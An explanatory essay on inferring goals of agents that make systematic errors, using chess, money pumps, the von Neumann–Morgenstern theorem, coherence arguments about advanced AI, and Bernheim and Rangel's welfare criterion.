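# Inferring the goals of agents whose systematic errors change as they become more capable

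## What it takes to attribute a goal to an agent that makes mistakes

Attributing a goal to an agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, means describing it as pursuing some objective in order to summarize, predict or explain what it does. This is harder when the agent keeps making the same mistake, because it could be failing to get one thing it wants or succeeding in getting another. Mistakes also tend to change as an agent becomes more capable, so a description that fits its early behavior may not fit what it does later.

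In game after game, a chess beginner puts her queen, the strongest piece on the board, where her opponent can capture it for nothing, and soon afterwards she loses the game. Almost anyone watching would say that she wants to win and plays badly, but those moves fit equally well with her wanting to lose the queen and being good at it.

When a chess beginner keeps losing her queen, observers reject the idea that she wants to lose it, mostly because of what else she does. She captures unprotected pieces and plays a checkmate in one move when she sees it. She groans when she loses her queen, and after a month of practice she loses it less often. This behavior is evidence only if we assume that the groan expresses disappointment, that she picks what she wants when the choice is easy, and that practice brings her closer to her goal. These assumptions are very reasonable, but they concern the link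 between her wants and her behavior, which a list of her moves doesn't include.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* interview, the computer scientist Stuart Russell defends the assumption that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one, which he calls "minimal rationality." One of his examples is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. An observer who took Lee to be perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose, since he made losing moves. In fact, he could not calculate the winning ones. For Russell, choices reveal a preference when they need hardly any calculation. If a player resigned every time he had an obvious immediate win, it would make no sense to say that he wanted to win.

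That assumption is modest, but it requires a prior judgment about what is obvious to this particular agent. The beginner does not see an attack on her queen down a long diagonal, though a club player would. An observer who assumed the attack was obvious to her would wrongly conclude that she wants to lose the queen.

### Errors, noise and capability

A policy is the complete rule for what an agent does in each situation. The beginner's policy gives the move she would play in every possible position, or the probability of each move. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical feedback on its actions, a reward function assigns numbers to states and actions, and the agent's task is to maximize them over time. For chess, it might assign 1 for delivering checkmate, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for everything else. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function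 from observed behavior. In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent's choices can be described as maximizing the expected value of those numbers.

Capability here means how well an agent performs on tasks with an agreed standard of success. Chess has an unusually good measure of it, the Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above her opponent scores about 0.91 points per game on average, with a win worth one point and a draw half. The agreed standard in chess is winning games, so if the beginner really were trying to lose her queen, her rating would be a poor measure of how well she gets what she wants.

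Noise is the variation in an agent's choices when it faces the same problem repeatedly. A systematic error is a departure from the agent's supposed goal that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. To tell them apart, a coach could give the beginner the same position a hundred times. If she loses the queen in eight tries, and a rook or a pawn in a few others, the losses look like noise. If she loses the queen ninety times, always to the same bishop, the error is systematic. Experienced players also make systematic errors. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams of chess programs in which one member stands in for a human, lists several from earlier research: people miss retreating moves more than advancing ones, cling to rules of thumb from chess clubs, and favor captures and checks over quieter moves.

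A pure noise model can still do well in the aggregate. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely, so that a blunder has an exact definition: a move that turns a forced win into something less, or a forced draw into a loss. Their model supposes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. With n legal moves, b of them blunders, the chance of a blunder is then

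b / (c(n − b) + b).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for amateurs playing online and c ≈ 100 for elite tournament players. In a position with twenty legal moves, half of them blunders, these values give error rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the elite players. The formula counts the bad moves but doesn't account for some being more tempting than others.

As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act optimally or "noisily" optimally, for instance choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. But people also make systematic errors, and when these repeat, they can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. Suppose an observer assumes that a chess player who wants to keep her queen loses it by accident in a certain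 position 10% of the time, and that a player who wants to lose it does so 90% of the time. After ten losses in a row, the observer's evidence favors "wants to lose it" by 9 to the power of 10, or about 3.5 billion, to one. If a single blind spot caused all ten losses, the observer was wrong to count them as independent evidence. To do better, he needs some account of the planner (Armstrong and Mindermann's word for the process, biases included, that turns a reward function into a policy), and he can't get that account from the moves alone.

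Language models show the same mixture. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key. Random errors would not favor the key's square. The model may slightly prefer to collect keys, or it may aim only for the goal and be distracted by the key, which Arghal and colleagues call a distractor. They also warn that capability confounds any measure of goals based on behavior alone, because an agent may consistently fail at something it is trying to do.

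### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes

Decision theory has a famous result that seems to promise a way from choices to goals. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. They imposed four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
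- Transitivity: if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then she ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she ranks B at least as high as A, then swapping A for B inside a larger lottery, with the rest unchanged, never makes that lottery worse for her.

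The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u that assigns each outcome a number such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Suppose a player is indifferent between a guaranteed draw and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of winning and a 1/4 chance of losing. If a loss has utility 0 and a win has utility 1, a draw has utility 3/4.

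This theorem is about what can represent an agent's preferences. It does not show that she calculates expected utilities, or that anything inside her corresponds to u. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes explicit that conclusions about the agent herself need a further premise. This premise, the "Reality Condition", is that anyone who fits the representation really has those beliefs and utilities. Several philosophers reject it because an agent who fits the description of an expected utility maximizer also fits other descriptions, including some on which her degrees of belief violate the laws of probability and she does not maximize expected utility.

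The axioms also exclude little behavior on their own. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), observes that any history of behavior is consistent with some utility function, since the agent might value exactly that history above all others. For example, some utility function ranks the beginner's lost games, move for move, above every other outcome. According to coherence arguments, an agent that violates the axioms will lose things it values for no gain, but this does not help to exclude that utility function.

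The axioms constrain choices only after someone has decided what the outcomes are. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Together these choices violate independence, so no utility function over sums of money describes them. This is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. These people may be making a systematic error, or they may just dislike ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for sure. If that disappointment counts as part of the outcome, their choices can satisfy independence, in which case they are not a mistake.

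Whether an agent can count as making a mistake also depends on what "preference" means. Some economists identify preferences with choices, or with dispositions to choose. Preferences are then automatically complete, since an agent must always pick something, but every choice also automatically matches the agent's preferences. If a beginner moves her queen to a square, she must have preferred it there. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices. This leaves room for mistakes, but it also means that choices alone do not settle what the preferences are.

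### Three uses of an attribution

How much of this matters depends on what the attribution is for. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak traces philosophers' interest in decision theory to two lines of thought, about how people ought to act and about what their actions reveal of their minds. Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. For an agent that makes mistakes, it helps to distinguish three purposes: summarizing its past choices, predicting its choices in new situations, and saying what would be good for it.

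A summary of behavior only has to be short and accurate. "She plays as if she wanted to lose her queen" is a fair summary of a beginner's first ten games, even if nobody believes she wants to lose it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief or a goal to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief or goal predicts what it does. The paper adds that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often lets an observer work out the third. An animal's desires are fairly safe to guess (food, escape, mating), so its behavior is informative about its beliefs. A language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain, and its actions alone are often not enough to determine either. The chess beginner is closer to the animals, because people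 who sit down to play chess nearly always want to win, and much of the evidence for her goal comes from that background knowledge.

The most demanding use of a goal attribution is to say what would be good for the agent. A coach who thinks a chess player wants to win will teach her to look down the diagonals, while a coach who thinks she wants to lose her queen will show her quicker ways of doing it. Two attributions can summarize and predict her present play equally well and still lead to opposite advice. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists, only a degree of fit between a formal model and the system it models. That seems right for summaries, and fit may be all anyone needs for prediction. The position is somewhat harder to defend for advice, because the coach has to choose between two models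 that fit equally well.

### Predicting across levels of capability

One way to test the rival descriptions is to change the agent's capability. An observer can fit a goal and an account of the agent's errors to its behavior at one level, then let the agent improve, or give it more time to think, and see whether the same goal predicts what it does now. Both descriptions of the beginner fit her first ten games, but they lead to different predictions about her hundredth. If she wants to win but overlooks diagonals, she will keep her queen more often once she learns to see them, whereas if she wants to lose the queen, she will lose it sooner.

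An agent's behavior can be tested against a goal only where the agent could achieve that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good, so aimless wandering is perfectly consistent with the goal of finding cheese. Similarly, if an agent is too weak to affect an outcome, its behavior is not evidence about whether it wants that outcome. Tom Everitt and co-workers, whose method Rajcic and Søgaard describe, account for inability by estimating an agent's capabilities in controlled tasks, computing the best behavior available to an agent with those capabilities, and comparing this with what the agent does. This correction is sensible, but it relies on an assumption about the agent's goals, namely that it tries its best in the controlled tasks.

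Chess gives a rough idea of what carries over from one skill level to another. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested ways of predicting the moves of online players in nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900. It first tried fifteen versions of the chess engine Stockfish, each restricted to a different depth of search. At almost every skill level, the stronger versions predicted human moves better, even though they play far better chess than people do. Apparently, assuming that players want to win helps predict even weak players' moves, and handicapping an engine adds mistakes unlike theirs. The paper's own system, Maia, used a separate model for each band, trained on human games, and predicted moves far more accurately than the engines. But each model did best near its own band, and *Maia-2* (2024) later found that the models for 1100 and 1900 lost much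 of their accuracy away from those levels. The goal of winning therefore helps predict moves across skill levels but says little about which mistakes players will make, while a model of one level's habits captures those mistakes but predicts less well at other levels. This is only an analogy to the test, since the experimenters knew the players' goal and did not have to infer it.

### Three ways errors may change

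As capability rises, a systematic error may shrink, persist or change direction. The closest real data come from Anderson and colleagues, who found that blunders become rarer on average as players' ratings rise. But when they looked at individual positions that had occurred thousands of times, the error rate fell with skill in many, stayed about level in several, and rose in several others. Strategy does not seem to explain the increases, because in the examples they show, the player had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up. An error that becomes more common has not necessarily changed direction, but these cases show that greater skill does not reduce every error.

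The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what an agent would do if it made no mistakes. Averaging over many repetitions removes most of the noise. What remains at capability k is

x(k) = g + b(k),

where g is what the agent would do without mistakes and b(k) is its systematic error at that level. The observer sees x and wants g. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a certain family of positions a player who made no mistakes would exchange queens 50 times in 100, and that the observer does not know this.

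| How the error changes | Exchanges per 100 at four rising levels of skill | What the observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | 90, 70, 60, 55 | The figures are closing in on 50 |
| Persists | 70, 70, 70, 70 | A constant bias of 20, or a player who likes exchanges and makes no mistake |
| Changes direction | 30, 45, 60, 70 | The trend passes 50 and keeps going |

When an error shrinks as players improve, an observer can follow the trend towards the goal without a theory of why they err. A persistent error produces no such trend. A player who aims at 50 with a bias of 20 and a player who aims at 70 with no bias behave identically at every level, so both descriptions pass the prediction test, and more data of the same kind will never separate them. An error that changes direction is worse in one respect, because it produces a misleading trend. The weakest players avoid exchanges, perhaps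 out of fear, and the strongest make too many, perhaps because someone taught them a rule. The right answer lies somewhere between the second and third levels, but nothing in the players' behavior shows where.

Even in the easy case, the observer can infer an aim of 50 only by assuming that the error shrinks to zero. The series 90, 70, 60, 55 also fits a player whose true aim is 45 and whose error shrinks toward a permanent floor of 5. The assumption is most plausible for mistakes that harm the agent in ways it can notice. Losing a queen is one of the most noticeable mistakes in chess, but a player may trade pieces slightly too often for a whole career without correcting the habit.

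## An agent with circular preferences, and what coherence arguments establish

Circular preferences, unlike a habit of trading chess pieces slightly too often, can cost an agent money and give it nothing in return, by its own reckoning. This is one of the main reasons to expect capable agents to get rid of them.

### The money pump

Suppose a collector compares three chess sets, A, B and C. She cares about looks, weight and compactness, and she prefers one set to another if it is better on at least two of the three.

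| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks | A | B | C |
| Weight | B | C | A |
| Compactness | C | A | B |

A beats B on looks and compactness, B beats C on looks and weight, and C beats A on weight and compactness. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay a penny to swap any of the three for one she prefers. A dealer finds her holding C.

1. He offers her B in exchange for C and a penny. She prefers B to C, so she accepts.
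2. He offers her A in exchange for B and a penny. She prefers A to B, so she accepts.
3. He offers her C in exchange for A and a penny. She prefers C to A, so she accepts.

She now has the set she started with and three fewer pennies, and the dealer can repeat the trades. After a hundred rounds she has lost $3. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function over the three sets describes her, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

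A cleverer collector could avoid most of the loss without changing her preferences. Suppose she knows that the dealer will offer exactly these three trades and will leave if she refuses one. Reasoning backwards, she sees that if she held A, she would accept the last trade and end up with C. So when she holds B, taking A means ending up with C, and she prefers B to C. She pays one penny for B and stops there. In the same rotation, she would stop at C if she started with A, and at A if she started with B. Anyone who watched a single run would think she had a sensible preference for the set she kept, but each starting point would suggest a different favorite.

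Philosophers who defend money-pump arguments therefore look for sequences of trades that exploit even an agent that knows every offer in advance. An observer may see an agent stop losing money because it has become better at planning, even though its preferences are as circular as before.

### Three ways to break the circle

Suppose the collector notices the problem and wants a consistent ranking. She can get one by reversing any one of her three preferences. (The example is an invented one, not a case from the literature.)

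| Preference she reverses | New ranking | Criterion with the same ranking | Her choice from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Looks | A |
| A over B | B, C, A | Weight | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | Compactness | C |

Each repair changes one of her three judgments, and all three protect her equally well from the dealer, but each gives her a different favorite. She could also become consistent by being indifferent between all the sets. Consistency alone doesn't favor any of these outcomes over the others.

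An observer might guess that she will give up whichever preference she holds most weakly. If she would pay five pennies to get A instead of B, or B instead of C, but only one penny to get C instead of A, the observer would conclude that A is her favorite. The guess is reasonable, but it adds an assumption about how she corrects herself. Perhaps the weak preference is the one she has thought about, and the strong ones are impulses.

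### From avoiding losses to maximizing utility

The money pump is the starting point for a larger argument about advanced AI. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a recent version: an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way around a cycle, so competition may gradually select for agents that are well described as maximizing some objective, even if nobody designed them that way. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to the AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky and separates three premises:

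- Exploitability: if an agent violates any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, someone could offer it a series of trades that it would accept and that would leave it with a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: AI systems with roughly human abilities or better will not be open to such trades.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility helps to predict what it will do.

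If exploitability and avoidance are both true, advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, so by the representation theorem some utility function will describe its choices. Informativeness, if true, would make that conclusion useful. Bales thinks all three premises are false as stated, but that weaker versions are worth keeping.

### Violations that cost nothing

The collector's cycle fits the exploitability premise well, but violations of Continuity do not. An agent can violate that axiom by refusing to run even a tiny risk of some terrible outcome. Bales, drawing on work by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, describes an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk of 10%, 1%, 0.1% or anything smaller. An AI might behave like this if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people. Its payments may look excessive, but each one buys a little safety, so there is no guaranteed loss.

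In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a more basic objection, that no theorem proves what the argument needs. Such a theorem would have to show that any agent whose choices cannot be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. "Dutch book" theorems are, but they concern bets that exploit inconsistent degrees of belief and do not constrain preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. It is easy to prove that an agent who pays for each trade around a cycle of preferences will lose money. That rules out cycles, but an agent without cyclic preferences can still be unable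 to rank many of its options.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. In his example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, but it is not indifferent between them either. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar, whereas adding a dollar to the egg might not settle the choice between the egg and the album. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

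Now let A-minus be the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A-minus but cannot rank B against either. It can first take A or move on, and if it moves on, it must choose between A-minus and B. Since it does not prefer A to B, it may move on, and since it does not prefer B to A-minus, it may then take A-minus. It would then have something worse than the egg it could have had, even though it knew all the options in advance.

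But its preferences never required it to do this. Thornley proposes that the agent never take an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After turning down A, it can't take A-minus under this rule, so it takes B. It still has no preference between B and A-minus, so the rule doesn't require it to act against any preference.

The rule works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered, and it can reason backwards from later choices. Such an agent turns down its current options only if at least one later option, C, is no worse than any of them. Suppose the rule then required the agent to take C when it preferred another available option, D. The rule can exclude D only if the agent has turned down something better than D. By transitivity, that option is also better than C, which contradicts C being no worse than anything the agent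 turned down. So the rule never forces the agent to take an option when it prefers another available one.

The rule also stops a dishonest trader from exploiting the agent's willingness to swap incomparable goods in either direction, as long as the agent remembers what it has given up. A theorem in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* comes closer to what Thornley says is missing. It gives premises about behavior in decision trees that hold if and only if the agent maximizes expected utility. One premise requires the agent's way of choosing to cover every logically possible finite tree. The economist Peter Hammond's approach, which the theorem uses, also requires the agent to act at a later point in a tree exactly as it would if the tree had begun there. An agent that follows Thornley's rule doesn't do that, because what it takes depends on what it has already refused. The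 theorem excludes such an agent by assumption, without showing that it loses anything.

John Wentworth and David Lorell make a different counterargument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had earlier pointed out that a market of traders who each maximize a utility function can be impossible to exploit even though the market itself does not maximize one, because its trades depend on the path it has taken. He and Lorell argue that a system of this kind has a reason to complete its preferences.

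For example, suppose two parts of an agent can each veto swaps, and a coin toss will decide which of two swaps becomes available. One swap is worth 3 to the first part and −1 to the second, and the other is worth −1 to the first and 3 to the second. Each part would veto the swap that makes it worse off, so neither swap would go through. If both parts agree beforehand to allow either swap, each can expect to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. Both should therefore want the agreement, and once they have made it, they act like a single agent that can rank all of these options.

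In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen answered by proving that an agent with incomplete preferences need not pursue dominated strategies if it chooses well among whole plans, whatever the size of the decision tree. A commenter on Petersen's article objected that the agent still fills in its preferences, only at the very beginning instead of gradually. Bales suspects that an exploitability argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model behavior, though he doesn't defend this at length.

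Petersen's results seem to show that an agent can have preferential gaps and avoid losses. The objection to them still matters for anyone trying to infer a goal, because an agent that avoids losses in this way may look as if it has no gaps. If it turns down the egg, it will then choose the album over A-minus, as someone who liked the album more would. A copy with the same preferences that turns down the album first may later choose the egg over the album minus a dollar. The two copies appear to have different preferences because they received their offers in a different order.

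Preferential gaps can also look like mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that forcing a fully rational agent to choose between incomparable options can make its rationality appear limited. Suppose the agent picks the egg over the album half of the time, picks A-minus over the album half of the time, and always picks the egg over A-minus. An observer who takes every even split to mean equal utility will conclude that the egg and A-minus are worth the same. That contradicts the agent's consistent choice of the egg over A-minus, and the observer may wrongly attribute the contradiction to an error by the agent.

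Even maximizing expected utility does not always rule out dominated choices. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) and the more technical *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) study the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. When the world has infinitely many possible states, these axioms allow an event with positive probability to consist of infinitely many pieces that each have probability zero. Suppose one act is better than another by 1 unit of utility on the first piece, ½ on the second, ⅓ on the third and so on, and equally good everywhere else. For any positive threshold, only finitely many pieces have a gain above it, and together they have probability zero. The expected gain is therefore smaller than any positive number, so it is zero. The two acts tie, and an agent that maximizes expected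 utility may choose the worse one. No real dealer could exploit this, but it means that neither maximizing expected utility nor avoiding dominated choices guarantees the other.

### Whether a capable agent would bother

The case for the avoidance premise is that engineers will make AI more competent, companies will drop the weaker systems, and AI will help build better AI. If open-ended losses are a form of incompetence, all of this should reduce them.

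Bales points out that some successful institutions make decisions in a way that can produce circular preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote, and a board of three can have circular preferences even if each member's own ranking is consistent. (The collector's preferences work the same way, with looks, weight and compactness in place of the three members.) Boards keep voting even though companies face fierce competition. Either nobody is exploiting these cycles to take their money, or voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

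An agent with circular preferences can be money-pumped only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them, and controls the goods being traded. Even perfectly consistent preferences would not protect it from fraud, threats or a trader who understands the stock market better. Teaching the agent about finance might do more good than spending the same effort on making its preferences consistent.

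Maximizing expected utility over a detailed description of the world is also computationally intractable, and Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture. An agent can reduce the computation by using a coarser description or by approximating, but then it may miss distinctions that matter. Bales also cites a finding that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. One possible reason is that an agent with a richer view of the world has more detailed preferences, and so more to keep consistent.

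He still thinks development will push AI some way toward resembling an expected utility maximizer, mostly in situations it meets often or in which someone is likely to exploit it. This weaker claim is plausible, and it suggests that an improving agent will be more consistent in some situations than in others. The collector might make her preferences consistent among the sets she trades every week but keep a cycle among sets she has only seen in catalogs. Her weekly trades would then be a poor guide to her other preferences.

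### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

Suppose that an AI does end up behaving like an expected utility maximizer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this tells us nothing about how it behaves, because some utility function fits not only any single history, as noted earlier, but any complete policy. For each history h and action a, let

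U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent with this policy gets 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better, so the policy maximizes U. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. Each maximizes a utility function of this kind, although none seems to be pursuing a goal and it is hard to see what exploiting them would mean.

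The same trick works for the collector. She might prefer B to C at noon, A to B at one o'clock, and C to A at two o'clock. Bales gives an equivalent example with an apple, a banana and a carrot. Described this way, her preferences contain no cycle, and she paid three pennies for an afternoon with different chess sets. The money pump shows that she made a mistake only if we already know that she cares about which set she ends up with. Bales thinks this defeats the informativeness premise unless there are independent grounds for limiting the utility functions and beliefs an AI could have.

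Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, but what matters is how likely different kinds of behavior are. Coherence could make some behavior much more common without making any behavior impossible. She also argues that an agent whose behavior looks coherent from the outside can be incoherent on the inside. For example, one couple might sit in a parked car because they are enjoying themselves, and another because one person wants to go to the mountains and the other wants to go to the sea. The second couple has a reason to change something, so their car will probably move sooner or later.

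Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. Some utility function fits this sequence perfectly. But if the program's internal workings favor better memberships and more money, and weigh them differently from one offer to the next, then the program and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses. Grace names three ways such a reason might have an effect: the agent corrects itself, the process that produces agents selects more coherent ones, or coherent agents outcompete the others.

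This is a good answer to the claim that coherence arguments have no force. But it relies on facts about the agent's internal workings that the agent's behavior does not reveal. If nothing inside the twitching robot resembles a preference, the pressure does not apply to it. Grace accepts this and adds that we do not know how strong the pressure is. It has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent, since people still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox.

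Others would rule out Shah's utility functions directly, either because they are too complicated or because they are about actions instead of outcomes. "It twitches" predicts the robot at least as well as a utility function that assigns the highest utility to those exact twitches, and it is much shorter. Shah expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because only a fairly simple function can be written down. One reason to focus on outcomes is that if developers train a system by grading results, strategies that run in circles will score badly and training will tend to remove them.

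Both restrictions are sensible, but they come from knowledge of how people build AI systems, not from the axioms. Shah treats the claim that humans are likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate argument, and he does not reject it. Training an agent by its results also does not determine what it will pursue. Levine notes that agents trained to maximize a reward often do not adopt that reward as their objective, especially in situations unlike those in training. Even where we can assume that the agent's goal is simple, this does not generally identify a single goal. The collector's three possible rankings are all about outcomes, and they are equally simple.

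### Predicting what an incoherent agent will become

We can use coherence arguments to learn something about an agent that errs now, provided we know what it counts as an outcome. If its preferences form a cycle, at least one of them will have to change before any utility function over those outcomes can describe the agent. We can't tell from the cycle which preference is mistaken.

Many systematic errors involve no cycle. The chess player who exchanges queens too often may have consistent preferences on every occasion, and so may the beginner who keeps losing her queen. If so, no dealer can take their money by leading them through a cycle of trades. Coherence arguments give no reason to expect these errors to disappear, or even to regard them as errors.

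Grace suggests that agents with real inconsistencies will usually come out of a reform much as they were, only less conflicted. Her example is a creature that has no settled exchange rate for a red ball and treats anything between ten and fifteen blue balls as acceptable. It is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. For many practical purposes, this may narrow the possibilities enough. An AI that starts out caring inconsistently about money and clicks will probably end up caring about both. But the collector's preferences form a cycle, which has no middle to settle on as a range does, and each of her three repairs is equally close to her present preferences.

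It is not even clear that she should want to make one. Bales imagines an AI with the same circular preferences designing a successor that satisfies the axioms. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to have A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would regard this as paying to make things worse. Any other strict ranking would cause the same kind of disagreement over a different pair. Grace makes a related concession in a footnote. She doubts that there is a well-defined right way for an agent to correct its own incoherent preferences, and thinks that what it does will depend on its design.

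To predict which chess set the collector will choose next year, we therefore need to know how she settles conflicts. If she decides to trust her eyes, she will choose A. If she decides that a good set should be heavy, she will choose B, and if she moves to a smaller apartment, she may well choose C. Every trade she made with the dealer is consistent with all three choices.

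## A diner whose choice depends on the order of the menu

An agent can contradict itself over just two options, without a cycle like the collector's. Suppose a restaurant has fruit, cake and stale bread for dessert. One regular customer takes fruit when fruit comes before cake on the menu, and cake when cake comes first. She never takes the bread if fruit or cake is available, wherever the bread appears on the menu.

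Behavioral welfare economics tries to work out what would be good for people who choose like this. Standard welfare economics assumes that someone is better off with whichever option she would choose, but the diner would choose either dessert depending on the order of the menu, which seems to have nothing to do with her interests. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment with the same problem. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and then decided at what prices they would sell it back. Every student would leave with either the mug or money, but the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12. Even if this gap is irrational, we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

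### Ranking only what she never reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rely on the choices that do not conflict and leave the rest undecided. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outsider judging the person's welfare treats as irrelevant. Other economists call it a frame. For the diner, X is the set of desserts on offer and d is their order. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation. The relation P* is then:

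x P* y if and only if, in every situation (X, d) where X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d).

In other words, x ranks above y if she never chooses y when x is available. She may choose a third dish instead of x.

For the diner, fruit and cake both rank above bread, but neither ranks above the other, because she takes whichever of the two comes first. An adviser who follows P* could tell the restaurant that she is better off with either than with bread, but could not recommend an order for the menu.

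If the diner is willing to take a dish from some menu, P* ranks nothing on that menu above it. P* is the most informative relation with this property. If another relation ranks x above y and P* does not, then in some situation she chooses y when x is available, and the other relation implies that she could have done better.

### Why P* has no cycles

A welfare criterion with cycles would be useless, because an adviser could recommend one improvement after another and bring the diner back to where she started. Bernheim and Rangel rule out cycles by assuming only that every finite set of options is the menu in at least one situation and that the person chooses something in every situation.

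Suppose P* contained a cycle, x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, and so on up to x_N P* x₁. In a situation where the menu consists of exactly these N options, she does not choose x₂, because x₁ is available. She does not choose x₃, because x₂ is available, and the same reasoning excludes every option up to x_N. She does not choose x₁ either, because x_N is available. So she chooses nothing, which contradicts the second assumption.

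The proof depends on the large menu. If the dealer always offers the collector two chess sets at a time, P* has the same cycle as her preferences. Once she chooses from all three, the cycle breaks. If she picks A, she has chosen A with C available, so C no longer ranks above A. P* still ranks A above B and B above C, but it doesn't rank A against C. Unlike the three repairs described earlier, this changes none of her choices, so she will still take C if the dealer offers her only A and C.

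### Which features belong to the dish

This method works for the diner only if a dessert's position on the menu is not part of the option she chooses. If "cake at the top of the menu" and "cake on the second line" are different options, she has never reversed a choice. Labelling each chess set with a time of day removed the collector's cycle in the same way. Bernheim and Rangel object that if every feature of a situation counts as part of the options, each option is available in only one situation, and choices then offer almost no guidance.

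To distinguish features of an option from conditions of choosing, they suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for the buyer, so color is a feature of the car. But if the waiter picks the diner's dessert, the order in which she would have read the menu no longer matters, so the order is a condition of her choosing. They don't insist on this test, and P* can be used however an economist separates features from conditions. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* disputes this part of the approach and argues that frames themselves matter for welfare.

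### Discarding choices made by mistake

An economist can make P* rank more pairs of options by using fewer situations. If the diner never takes cake over fruit in a large set of situations, she never does so in any part of that set, but the reverse does not hold. It is hard, though, to justify leaving a situation out. The main reason Bernheim and Rangel accept is that the person was wrong about what the options were. In one of their examples, an American visitor to Britain looks left, steps into the road and is hit by a car coming from the right, and nobody would infer that he wanted to be hit.

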